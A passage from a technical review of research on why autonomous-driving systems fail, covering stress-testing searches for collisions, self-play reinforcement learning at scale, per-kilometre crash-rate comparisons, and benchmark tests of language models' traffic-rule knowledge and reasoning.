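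Whether a scenario is hard also depends partly on the planner. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the failures of five planners on the NAVSIM benchmark. Depending on the pair of planners, only 17% to 44% of their combined failures were common to both. People also examined planned paths in 151 long-tail scenes for dangers that an expert's path avoided. They found such dangers in 65% of one planner's paths and 51% of another's, with an overlap of 73%. The overlap would be about 40% if the two planners' failures were independent, so some scenes seem to be difficult for both.

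### Searching for collisions

Fail2Drive uses changes chosen by hand. Failure search instead uses an algorithm to alter a scenario repeatedly and look for changes that lead to a crash. In adaptive stress testing, the algorithm is a reinforcement-learning agent that controls disturbances in the simulation. It earns more reward for causing a crash with likely disturbances than with unlikely ones.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this method to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the agent adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Its reward is:

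- at each step, the log-probability of the error it adds
- at the end, 0 after a collision, or −5,000 − 1,000 × the smallest distance between the vehicles if there was none

The size of a typical error grows with distance. At 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres.

Random errors drawn from this distribution caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training episodes, the stress-testing agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The researchers then moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away without retraining the agent. All 100 episodes in each version ended in a collision, so the agent's success did not depend on a coincidence of timing in one scenario.

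A few weaknesses can cause hundreds of crashes. Warner and colleagues sorted 300 crashes into three clusters using principal component analysis, which summarises the main ways the crashes' error sequences differ. They then reconstructed a typical error sequence for each cluster. These sequences reproduced the collisions in every scenario the researchers tested, so engineers can investigate three patterns instead of 300 separate crashes.

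Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Conflict-driven search tries to find more varied ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. Their search has two stages:

1. A genetic algorithm changes the speeds and lane changes of the other vehicles, and favours scenarios with more conflicts involving the ego vehicle.
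2. The search takes the scenario with the most conflicts and adjusts the other vehicles around those moments, for example by making a car ahead brake, until a collision occurs.

The researchers tested Baidu's Apollo 7.0 driving system in simulation on a straight road with two other vehicles. Over three runs of 1,600 search steps each, the method found 9 to 12 types of collision per run, averaging 11. AV-Fuzzer, an earlier method that looks directly for near-collisions, found about as many collisions (an average of 302, against 310 for the new method) but only five types. Without its first stage, the new method found seven types, and when random changes also replaced the targeted adjustments, it found four. The researchers sorted the collisions into types by eye, so another team might count the types differently.

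In one of the crashes, a car began to move into Apollo's lane, abandoned the manoeuvre and then merged back. Apollo did not slow down in time and hit it.

### Unlikely and unavoidable crashes

An algorithm that can change traffic freely may produce crashes that would never happen on a road or that no driver could avoid. *CounterScene* (2026) argues that collisions caused by implausible movements have little value for testing, because a competent planner wouldn't encounter them in practice.

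The truck study partly answers this objection. Warner and colleagues also used a diffusion model to search for more probable errors. Its error sequences were about as likely as the random ones, and the search found nine collisions in 300 runs. The researchers classed four of these as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could, and they attributed the other five to the planner. However, an earlier decision to slow down might have prevented some of the four, because the required braking did not exceed the truck's limit until an average of 0.23 seconds before impact.

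Chen and colleagues recorded only collisions that Apollo caused. Their strongest braking adjustment slows another car by 6 metres per second within one second, which is hard but physically realistic. The sequence of movements around the braking may still be very rare.

Neither search measures how often such crashes would happen on the road. The stress-testing agent reached its 94.6% success rate after training to cause collisions. The 2,000 random runs without a crash are a better guide to frequency, and they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% per cut-in. That figure still depends on the assumed errors, which Warner and colleagues set as an upper limit for an acceptable perception system and did not measure on a truck.

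The truck's crashes also began with false information about the other vehicle's position. More accurate sensing could have prevented them, but in the five avoidable cases, a planner that allowed for the possible error might have left a larger gap. If the truck's planner ignored a known uncertainty, it made a reasoning error similar to treating the space behind a parked van as empty. Testing this would require rerunning the same error sequences with a planner that accounts for the uncertainty.

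## Reinforcement learning with very large amounts of simulated practice

A recorded data set contains only the situations its drivers encountered, but a simulator can keep generating new ones until the computing budget runs out. If coverage gaps are the main cause of collisions, a policy that practises for hundreds or thousands of simulated years should almost stop colliding. Several research groups have trained such policies through self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a scene.

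### How self-play works

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a small policy this way in a day on a single graphics processor. Their simulator took its streets, starting positions and destinations from nine-second recordings of real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but the policy did not copy how the recorded drivers steered or braked. Training repeats four steps:

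1. Ten times a second, each vehicle receives its own speed and size, the relative position of its destination, up to 200 points that describe the road within 50 metres, and the position, size, heading and speed of other vehicles in that range. It receives no history and no information about where the others are going.
2. The policy assigns a probability to each of 91 actions, which combine seven levels of acceleration with 13 steering angles. The simulator draws an action for every vehicle and moves them all.
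3. A vehicle earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road.
4. After about half a million steps, the training algorithm updates the policy, and all the vehicles continue with the new version.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Part of the network, the critic, estimates the total discounted reward that a vehicle can expect from its current state. The advantage of an action, A, is how much better things went than the critic expected. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To stop one lucky batch from changing the policy too much, it maximises the average of

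min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If braking had a probability of 10% and went better than expected, this batch gives no incentive to raise the probability above 12%.

At first the vehicles move at random and crash constantly. As the policy improves, the vehicles around each one also drive better, and the interactions become harder without anyone designing them. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum.

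### Ten thousand unseen scenes

Cornelisse and colleagues trained the policy on 10,000 scenes and tested it on 10,000 others. In the average test scene, 99.81% of vehicles reached their destination, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These figures include many vehicles that started right next to their destination. Without them, 99.2% arrived, 1.8% collided and 0.6% left the road.

About 9% of the test scenes (896) were not perfectly solved, meaning that at least one vehicle collided, left the road or failed to arrive. Most of these scenes had a single failure. The data set has about 33 controllable vehicles per scene, so a failure rate of only 0.3% per vehicle would produce at least one failure in about 9% of scenes.

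In scenes the policy had practised, 0.38% of vehicles collided, which is almost as high as the rate in new scenes. So few of the remaining collisions happened because a scene was new, though others could still be due to too little practice on some kinds of scene. Judging by the batch sizes, each scene came up only a few dozen times, and performance was still improving slowly when training ended. The network also had only about 50,000 parameters, so it may have been too small to represent a better policy.

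The researchers examined the worst 0.5% of scenes for each type of failure. Roundabouts, which are rare in the data, made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Other failures involved tight corners, parking lots and large vehicles, or crowded junctions where one driver has to yield to another. The roundabouts suggest a coverage gap, while the crowded junctions could reflect either a coverage gap or reasoning errors. The study gives no count of failures caused by errors in the simulator or the recordings.

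Vehicles with distant destinations also failed more often, because they tried to squeeze past others before the nine seconds ran out. The reward may have encouraged this. A collision did not end the drive, so a car that reached its destination after one brief collision earned 0.25 before discounting, while one that waited safely and ran out of time earned nothing.

One experiment tested directly for a coverage gap. Fewer than 2% of vehicles in the training data made a U-turn or drove in reverse, and most of those that reversed were leaving a parking space. In 13 test scenes, the researchers moved the destinations behind the vehicles. The share of vehicles that arrived fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. After 15 minutes of extra training on those scenes, all the vehicles arrived. The failure to arrive meets the definition of a coverage gap because more practice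 with the same method fixed it. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same 13 scenes, so the policy may not have learned to make U-turns elsewhere.

Training on a greater variety of maps reduces collisions only up to a point. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied the number of maps used for self-play and tested the policies among simple rule-based drivers. The at-fault collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000, but did not clearly change with 50,000 (3.8%). Either the remaining collisions had another cause, or the policy needed more training to benefit from the additional maps.

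### GIGAFLOW and 1.6 billion kilometres

Apple's GIGAFLOW comes much closer to unlimited practice. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It practised on eight synthetic maps, which the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored. Up to 150 road users shared a map, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and one network controlled them all. Each had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic. When controlling a road user, the network received that user's reward weights but not those of its neighbours, so it had to cope with drivers whose style it did not know.

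Most of this practice was uneventful, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. The training algorithm therefore discarded samples with an advantage close to zero, which made up as much as 80% of the total.

Some skills took a very large amount of practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. Vehicles from the left lane still merged unreliably after 3 million km of training, but they all got through without incident after 90 million km. At a junction where three streams of traffic had to merge, driving became reliable only after 1.6 billion km. The network and training method did not change, so the earlier failures were coverage gaps as defined here.

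Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax.

| Cause, as the researchers judged it | nuPlan (1,118 scenarios) | Waymax (44,097 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid starting state or sensor noise | 9 | 78 |
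| Behaviour of other road users | 6 | 104 |
| GIGAFLOW at fault, and avoidable | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 187 |

Five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenarios is about one in 8,800, which strongly supports the prediction for situations like those in the simulator. However, the researchers judged their own system, though they published videos of the failures. Some collisions in the second row might also have been avoidable with more caution. In two of the nuPlan cases, another vehicle ran a red light, and a driver who approached the junction more slowly might have had time to stop.

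### A second attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system using a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies, each for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. One used Deep Sets, a network design that summarises all nearby objects by taking maximum values. The other used a transformer, which can relate each object to every other.

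| Driver | Simulated practice | Parameters | Waymax scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | 9,500 years | 6 million | 0.43% |
| Tartu transformer | 57 years | 638,000 | 2.20% |
| Tartu Deep Sets | 630 years | 596,000 | 4.32% |
| Recorded human driver | | | 0.61% |

The transformer had about half the collision rate of the Deep Sets policy after one-eleventh as much practice. Both received the same kinds of information about the scene, so the transformer evidently learned more from its practice because of its better network design. Thousands more years of practice might also have prevented some of the Deep Sets policy's extra collisions.

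The measure is noisy. In the last row, replaying the human driver's path produced a "collision" in 0.61% of scenarios, even though the recorded drivers rarely or never crashed. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures of their policies. In 20% of them, another vehicle had appeared directly in front of or inside the car. Most of the others were real driving errors, such as cutting too close to the road edge or leaving too little room when passing.

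### Self-play from camera images

All these policies received exact object positions from a simulator. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended the approach to camera images in three stages:

1. A "teacher" policy with access to exact positions learned through self-play, over 25 billion steps.
2. A larger "student" network learned from simple rendered images in which vehicles are boxes and lane markings are flat strips. The student drove every vehicle. From each situation it reached, the researchers ran a parallel simulation with the teacher driving, and the student learned to output the teacher's path. This is a form of DAgger, with the teacher as the expert.
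3. The researchers retrained only the image-processing part of the student, so that real photographs produced the same internal features as the box images.

They then tested the student in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real scenes. A student planner that outputs a single path had a driving score of 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same design trained to copy human driving. Behaviour cloning in the box simulator gave 18.6, and DAgger with the student controlling only one vehicle gave 30.1. Most of the gain therefore came from practising in the states that the student's own mistakes produced, and a smaller part from having copies of the student drive the other vehicles.

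Collision results were mixed. On the NAVSIM benchmark, a planner that scores 64 candidate paths improved its no-collision score from 90.2 to 93.7 in scenes where the car started out of position. The single-path planner improved slightly in those scenes but fell from 96.1 to 90.2 in ordinary ones. In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other drivers try to cause a crash, the 64-path planner scored 21.6 for driving after self-play and 32.5 after copying humans. Rowe and colleagues found that the version trained on human driving tended to go fast and outrun its attackers, while the self-play version gave way and got stuck. Across all HUGSIM scenes, the self-play version collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the other version.

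Good decisions also depended on the third stage. When the researchers left out the step that matched the internal features, the single-path planner's score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, even though the path-planning part of the network was unchanged.

### What more practice does not cover

If a simulator cannot produce a situation, the policy will never encounter it in training, however long it trains. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their box world has no debris, unusual obstacles, weather or changes in lighting. Cornelisse and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. GIGAFLOW includes all three, but its policy receives only the size, position, heading and velocity of other road users. A worker waving cars through a red light would appear as a small stationary object near a stop line, so more practice in that simulator would not teach the policy what the wave means.

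Self-play also produces its own driving conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between two copies of a self-play policy, one driving on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. Every encounter would end in a crash if neither car slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the stop line changed the outcome in only one. The copies had learned to avoid each other without relying on the right-of-way rule that human drivers use. A person on the side road might wait for the self-play car to pass, as the law requires, while the car also waits. A person on the main road might not slow down when the self-play car pulls out. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that policies trained this way may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

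Randomising the reward weights makes the simulated drivers more varied, but it doesn't make them drive like humans. In the Tartu training runs, it also showed that careful drivers did little to compensate for careless ones. At least one vehicle with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range was involved in 49% of collisions, although such vehicles should be present in only about 19% of random pairs. The other driver's penalty made little difference.

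Practice can strengthen bad behaviour if the reward permits it. In the Tartu simulator, a car lost reward when it crossed a red stop line, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction. The transformer learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This detour accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the others happened because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. The policy had trained extensively on red lights, so the reward was at fault, and more practice would probably have made the detour more reliable.

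The same policy had no reward for stopping at stop signs. It failed to stop and created a dangerous situation in 14% of 117 stop-sign violations. It also drove across the crosswalk in front of a moving pedestrian in 15% of 64 test scenes. A penalty for failing to yield might prevent this, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. PlusAI (2026) trains its truck-driving system with self-play but still uses a separate safety layer to check the planned paths for collisions.

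### How rare failures cluster

A well-trained policy may fail so rarely that random tests reveal little about where it fails. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) studied this problem in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and making a humanoid robot walk. Their trained agents failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The researchers checked that even the hardest starting states were solvable, so the failures came from the agents' wrong actions.

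On a map of starting states, some failures filled continuous blocks, while others were isolated points surrounded by successes. The test method looks for both. It starts with the states that should be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting quickly, and then places each new test in the largest untested gap. For the pole, this found the first failure after 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing. For the humanoid robot, it took 525 tests instead of 1,261.

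A block of failures could be a region where the agent had too little practice, or one where the task is harder. Isolated failures are harder to explain by a missing kind of situation, because the agent succeeds in nearly identical states. They may instead come from small irregularities in the function the network learned. Retraining the agents with extra practice in either kind of region would help distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues did not do this. None of the tasks involves traffic, so the proportions could be quite different for a driving policy. However, if driving failures also include isolated points, a policy that passes a test with a pedestrian at 20 metres could fail with one at 21.

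### Failure rates per scenario and per kilometre

Driving on public roads requires very low crash rates. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and 24,800 km per crash for a narrower group in San Francisco. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their simulated vehicles crash about once every 30 minutes. At 50 km/h, that is once every 25 km, or about a thousand times as often as the San Francisco drivers. This may understate the problem, because the estimate fits the 0.44% collision rate, which includes vehicles that hardly move. With nine-second scenes, the 1.8% rate for the other vehicles implies a crash about every eight minutes.

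GIGAFLOW shows that the result depends heavily on the test. Each Waymax scenario covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 together cover less than 4,410 km.

| Driver and type of event | Distance per event |
|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW in Waymax, all collisions | under 24 km |
| GIGAFLOW in Waymax, at-fault and avoidable collisions | under 900 km |
| Human drivers in San Francisco, crashes | 24,800 km |
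| Human drivers in the United States, police-reported crashes | 829,000 km |
| GIGAFLOW among copies of itself, all incidents | over 3 million km |

The last figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers reduced the random disturbances and gave every vehicle reward weights that favoured safety. The figure is more than 3,000 times the at-fault figure from Waymax, and neither is an estimate of how the policy would perform on a real road. By the same conversion, the recorded human drivers in Waymax would crash about every 16 km.

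The conversion fails for several reasons. If the scenarios contain more merges and unprotected turns than ordinary driving, each kilometre is more dangerous than a typical one. The simulator counts any overlap between two boxes as a collision, while police reports omit many minor impacts. A scenario may also begin a second before a crash that a careful driver would have avoided by slowing down earlier. However, the simulator can also miss collisions, because a nine-second scene ends before a slow drift or a poor choice of lane can cause harm.

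The sample is also too small, even if the scenarios represented ordinary driving perfectly. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than once per 829,000 km would take about 25 million crash-free scenarios of 100 metres each. The 1,118 nuPlan scenarios cover at most 112 km in total.

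## Examinations of what language models know about driving

A policy trained by self-play cannot learn what a road worker's wave means if nobody in the simulator waves. A language model may already have learned this from text, which is one reason to use such models for driving. Researchers have tested what the models know by asking them questions, often with images, rather than having them drive.

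### The case that reasoning is the bottleneck

Yu and colleagues think reasoning is becoming the main bottleneck, and they base this view on a hierarchy with three levels. The sensorimotor level covers detecting objects and carrying out steering and braking commands. The egocentric level covers responding to nearby road users, such as braking when the car ahead slows down. The social-cognitive level requires common sense, knowledge of traffic law and an understanding of other people's intentions. Yu and colleagues place seven challenges in the upper two levels and consider the three social-cognitive ones largely unsolved.

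| Level | Challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Combining different kinds of sensor data | Working out which vehicle ran a red light |
| Egocentric | Coping with poor sensing and a model's own hallucinations | Inferring a hidden hazard because the car ahead brakes suddenly |
| Egocentric | Balancing speed against depth of reasoning | Finding a gap while merging onto a busy highway |
| Egocentric | Fitting decisions to physical limits | Slowing for a sharp bend on a slippery road |
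| Social-cognitive | Handling the long tail | Obeying an officer who signals "stop" at a green light |
| Social-cognitive | Following traffic law | Deciding whether local rules allow the use of a bus lane |
| Social-cognitive | Interacting with people | Judging from posture whether a pedestrian will cross |

They argue that nobody can list every rare situation in advance, so a system that only matches patterns in its data will eventually fail. They conclude that the solution is better reasoning rather than more data, and that language models can provide it because training on text gives them a large store of common sense.

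This argument combines two separate benefits. To obey the officer, the car must know that an officer outranks a traffic light and apply that fact. A car that lacks the fact has a coverage gap, which text may fill as well as driving recordings would. Yu and colleagues describe this case as a problem of decision rather than perception, but in Bossen's tests, models often failed to recognise traffic gestures.

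Reports from Waymo and Cruise that attribute failures to a "planning discrepancy" or "prediction discrepancy" have been cited as evidence of the shift towards reasoning. These labels show which part of the system failed, but not whether more data would have prevented the failure. An examination can test this more directly because the examiner controls what information the model receives.

### Scores on general driving examinations

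*DriveQA* (2025) points out that knowledge tests cover signs and rules that seldom appear in recorded driving. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLADBench, one of the broadest tests. It has about 12,000 questions, divided into five domains and 29 tasks, on 2,000 still scenes and 3,000 moving ones. Most are multiple choice, with four to ten similar options.

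None of the 20 models they compared reached 60%. The table shows the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the third best, GPT-4o. It also shows a small model, InternVL2-4B, before and after Li and colleagues trained it on 1.4 million driving questions and 1.3 million general ones.

| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | Small model before training | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
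| Right of way | 81 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Meaning of lights, signs and markings | 71 | 69 | 49 | 66 |
| Intentions of other road users | 54 | 48 | 42 | 53 |
| Past behaviour of other road users | 50 | 53 | 44 | 43 |
| Choice of manoeuvre | 48 | 48 | 48 | 57 |
| Which signs and lights apply to which lanes | 40 | 41 | 26 | 43 |
| All questions | 58 | 56 | 45 | 57 |

These scores overstate the models' accuracy, because on most tasks 20 of the 100 points are for answering in the required format. If every answer had the right format, a score of 48 for choosing a manoeuvre would mean only about 35% of the choices were correct.

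The best models did much better on right of way than on choosing a manoeuvre, so they often knew a rule but couldn't decide what to do. Training almost closed the gap between the small model and one 18 times its size, which suggests that the small model had made many of its errors because it lacked knowledge. But training didn't help with questions about past behaviour.

*Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers what learner drivers study. Its Intelligent Driving Knowledge Base (IDKB) contains driving manuals and theory-test questions from 15 countries, plus questions about traffic signs in simulated scenes. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others require a written answer, which the researchers compare with a reference. GPT-4o had the highest overall score of 15 models, at 0.64 out of 1, while the best open model scored 0.45. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on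 the simulated signs but 0.54 on the theory tests, which put more weight on laws and driving technique.

The open models got only 9% to 20% of the single-answer theory questions right. Guessing would give 25% with four options and about 17% with six, so difficulties with the format or the nine languages probably explain part of the result. Fine-tuning on the manuals and on other questions raised the theory scores of four open models by 80% to 100%, and the best reached 0.52. The researchers had used GPT-4o to produce rewritten versions of the theory questions. If versions of the same question ended up in both the training and test sets, some of this gain came from memorisation.

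A language model can pass a driving theory test and still detect hazards very poorly. In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave 16 models practice questions for the British test. GPT-4o correctly answered 97% of the text questions and 80% of those with images. Its average of 88% was above the pass mark of 86%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it with 85%.

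The second part of the British test uses video clips, and candidates must respond as soon as a hazard starts to develop. Pei and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version on 54 clips, and both failed. Fewer than one in five of the models' hazard warnings were correct.

### Hazards hidden from the camera

Common sense should be especially useful when a car cannot see part of the scene. *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces 53,895 five-second clips from the CARLA simulator in which part of the camera image is missing. A model has to infer what is in the missing area and how it is moving, then choose whether to keep going or to stop and observe first.

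GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2 Flash were good at inferring traffic lights and stop signs but poor at inferring pedestrians and bicycles. They also often chose to stop when the car could have continued. A model with only two billion parameters, fine-tuned on these clips, inferred pedestrians and bicycles more accurately than either.

The improvement suggests a coverage gap, though the small model may partly have learned where CARLA tends to place people. Some of the original errors may not have been faults, because an empty-looking pavement gives few clues about whether a pedestrian is behind the missing part of the image, whereas a junction gives strong clues that a traffic light is present. As with the parked van discussed earlier, a good driver would allow for a person who probably isn't there, but a test that accepts only one answer for what the hidden object is cannot measure whether a model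 does this.

### Errors that disappear when the model has the rule

Researchers can separate missing facts from wrong inferences by giving the model the relevant rule. If the model then answers correctly, it had lacked the rule or failed to recall it. If it still answers wrongly, it either reasoned incorrectly or misread the scene.

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of this kind. Its DriveReg data set has 360 text scenarios and 140 real scenes with camera images, from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. The model labels each possible action, such as turning left while slowing down, as legal or illegal and as safe or unsafe. An action counts as safe only if it follows both the law and official safety advice. Accelerating towards an empty crosswalk, for example, is legal but not safe.

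A search program compares a description of the scene with local laws and manuals, picks out the most similar paragraphs, and selects the most relevant sentences from them. In a check on 20 hard Boston scenarios, it found every relevant rule in all 20, while three other search methods did so in 10 to 12.

The next table covers the 60 hard text scenarios, which involve unusual local rules or at least three rules at once.

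| Model | Legality: correct without rules | Legality: correct with rules | Legality errors removed | Safety: correct without rules | Safety: correct with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 92% | 56% | 84% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 96% | 73% | 86% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88% | 95% | 58% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 95% | 64% | 88% | 90% |

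More than half of the legality errors disappeared, so missing or forgotten rules were the main cause. In the 300 ordinary text scenarios, the same help removed only 10% to 38% of these errors, probably because the models already knew most of the common rules. These shares are rough because they come from differences of a few percentage points.

These scenarios had no images for the models to misread, so the remaining errors were mostly reasoning errors, provided the search had found the right rules. When Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4o the retrieved rules along with instructions to reason step by step and some worked examples, its accuracy in the hard scenarios rose from 95% to 99% on legality and from 90% to 94% on safety. These gains support that explanation, although the worked examples may also have added some knowledge.

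Supplying rules helped much less with safety, removing at most 29% of the errors. Advice such as "use caution" leaves the model to work out what caution requires in a particular scene.

With real images, the system sometimes mistook a solid lane marking for a broken one, an error that legal text cannot correct. VLADBench includes a similar test in which the researchers supply facts about the scene, such as the type and state of each traffic light, instead of the law. This improved results by 10% on matching lights to lanes and by 20% on judging lane changes, but accuracy stayed at about 60%. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to weak spatial reasoning. However, the model still had to find the lights and lanes in the image, so perception errors may also have contributed.

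### A right turn on red in Singapore

In one DriveReg scene, a car in Singapore is about to turn right at a red light. This is illegal there but often legal in the United States. The DriveReg system gave the correct answer. Suppose another model, looking at the camera image, answers that the turn is legal. Three further questions would help to find the cause:

1. Describe the scene in words, including the red light, and ask again. If the answer is now correct, the model had probably misread the image.
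2. If it is still wrong, add Singapore's rule to the prompt. A model that continues to call the turn legal has made a reasoning error, because it has both the facts and the rule.
3. If the rule corrects the answer, start a new session and ask only whether Singapore allows right turns on red. A wrong answer points to a coverage gap. A correct one means that the model had learned the rule but had not applied it to the scene, which is a reasoning error.

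The comparison by Cai and colleagues corresponds to the second step. Without the third step, some of the errors that disappeared could have come from the models failing to recall rules they had already learned.

A wrong answer at the third step may still come from a reasoning error. Drivers in Singapore keep to the left, so a right turn there crosses the path of oncoming vehicles, unlike in the United States. A model with this information could have inferred that the American exception was unlikely to apply.

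### When two rules conflict

A newer test, *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures how well models combine traffic rules. It has about 70,000 four-option questions based on the rules of five countries, with each question illustrated by four frames from CARLA. The first of its five levels tests single rules. The next three combine rules about fixed features such as signs, rules about other road users, or both. At the fifth level, one rule requires an action that another forbids, and the model must decide which takes priority.

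GPT-5 pro scored highest of 14 models at every level. The table also shows a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with two kinds of help.

| Level | GPT-5 pro, images | GPT-5 pro, text only | Qwen3-VL-8B, images | With step-by-step prompting and retrieved rules | With fine-tuning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule | 87% | 89% | 72% | 76% | 90% |
| Fixed features | 84% | 87% | 67% | 69% | 90% |
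| Other road users | 72% | 78% | 64% | 68% | 84% |
| Both | 70% | 76% | 55% | 60% | 79% |
| Conflicting rules | 44% | 47% | 35% | 41% | 60% |

If GPT-5 pro has learned each rule with a probability of 87%, and its gaps are independent, it should have learned both rules in about 76% of pairs. Its scores at the three middle levels are close to that, so these gaps could explain most of the errors there. They cannot explain its score of 44% on conflicting rules. Misread images contribute little to the errors, since replacing the images with text added only three points.

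A reasoning error is the obvious explanation, but the model may also be missing a third fact, that one rule takes priority over the other. Ma and colleagues use priority principles to determine the correct answers and cite Chinese traffic law for those principles, although the questions cover five countries. Human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample correctly, so people apparently know the principles. Adding retrieved rules to step-by-step prompting raised five open models' scores on conflicts by only four to five points, but it is unclear how often the retrieved text included the relevant principle. Giving the models that principle directly would be a better test.

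Fine-tuning raised the same five models' scores on conflicts by another 17 to 24 points. Training on more examples of the same kind therefore prevented many of the errors, so those errors meet the definition of a coverage gap. They were also reasoning errors if the models already had the rules and the priority principle.

GPT-5 pro and the other models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and those in the older tests are mostly from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models may score higher.

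### From a correct answer to a safe manoeuvre

An examination question points to what matters and usually lists the possible answers, but on the road the model has to notice the hazard unprompted and respond in time. The difference can be large, as GPT-4o's results on the British test show. Even in DriveReg, where the possible actions are listed, GPT-4o took about two seconds per decision when it wrote out its reasoning and one second when it gave only the labels.

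Hu and colleagues also tested whether better answers led to better driving. They masked important objects in the camera images of two simulated driving systems and let language models take over, with either GPT-4o-mini or the fine-tuned model inferring the hidden hazards. Although the fine-tuned model had been more accurate on pedestrians and bicycles in the question test, driving scores with it were higher in four of eight comparisons and lower in the other four. All the differences were within the variation between runs.

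Training on examination questions can still improve planning. Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning on DriveCombo reduced the average distance between one model's planned path and the recorded human path from 3.24 to 2.68 metres. But this was an open-loop test, and a path closer to the human one is not necessarily safer. The test also does not show whether the model's path follows from its own reasoning, which would require experiments on the model's internals.

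The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. Lu and colleagues collected theory questions from the internet, and Pei and colleagues used published practice questions, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. VLADBench takes its scenes from 12 public data sets, five of which also supplied training data for the small model that improved so much. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a more recent driving model, was trained on 24 public question sets, some of which share source material with VLADBench. Its developers used only the training portions of those sets, which prevents overlap only if VLADBench took its scenes from the other portions.

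Memorised answers would also distort the supplied-rule comparison. A model that remembered the answer to a question would get it right without the rule, so the comparison would miss a coverage gap that could reappear in a slightly different situation on the road. Altering a familiar question so that its correct answer changes, for example by changing the country or the colour of the light, would help detect memorisation.

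## Experiments that locate the error inside the model

A driving model can answer a question about a hazard correctly and still drive into it, because a decision takes several steps and any of them can fail. If a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb, the system has to predict that she will step out, choose to brake, and output a path that slows the car. Two studies from 2026 tried to find the step that fails. In one, researchers read and edited the predictions inside small driving policies. In the other, researchers compared the actions stated in models' reasoning traces with the paths the models output.

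### Reading a policy's predictions

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied three policies trained on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They were a behaviour cloning policy, a reinforcement learning policy, and SMART, an imitation model that predicts the movements of many vehicles at once. All three receive the positions and movements of nearby vehicles as numbers, so misread camera images cannot explain their errors.

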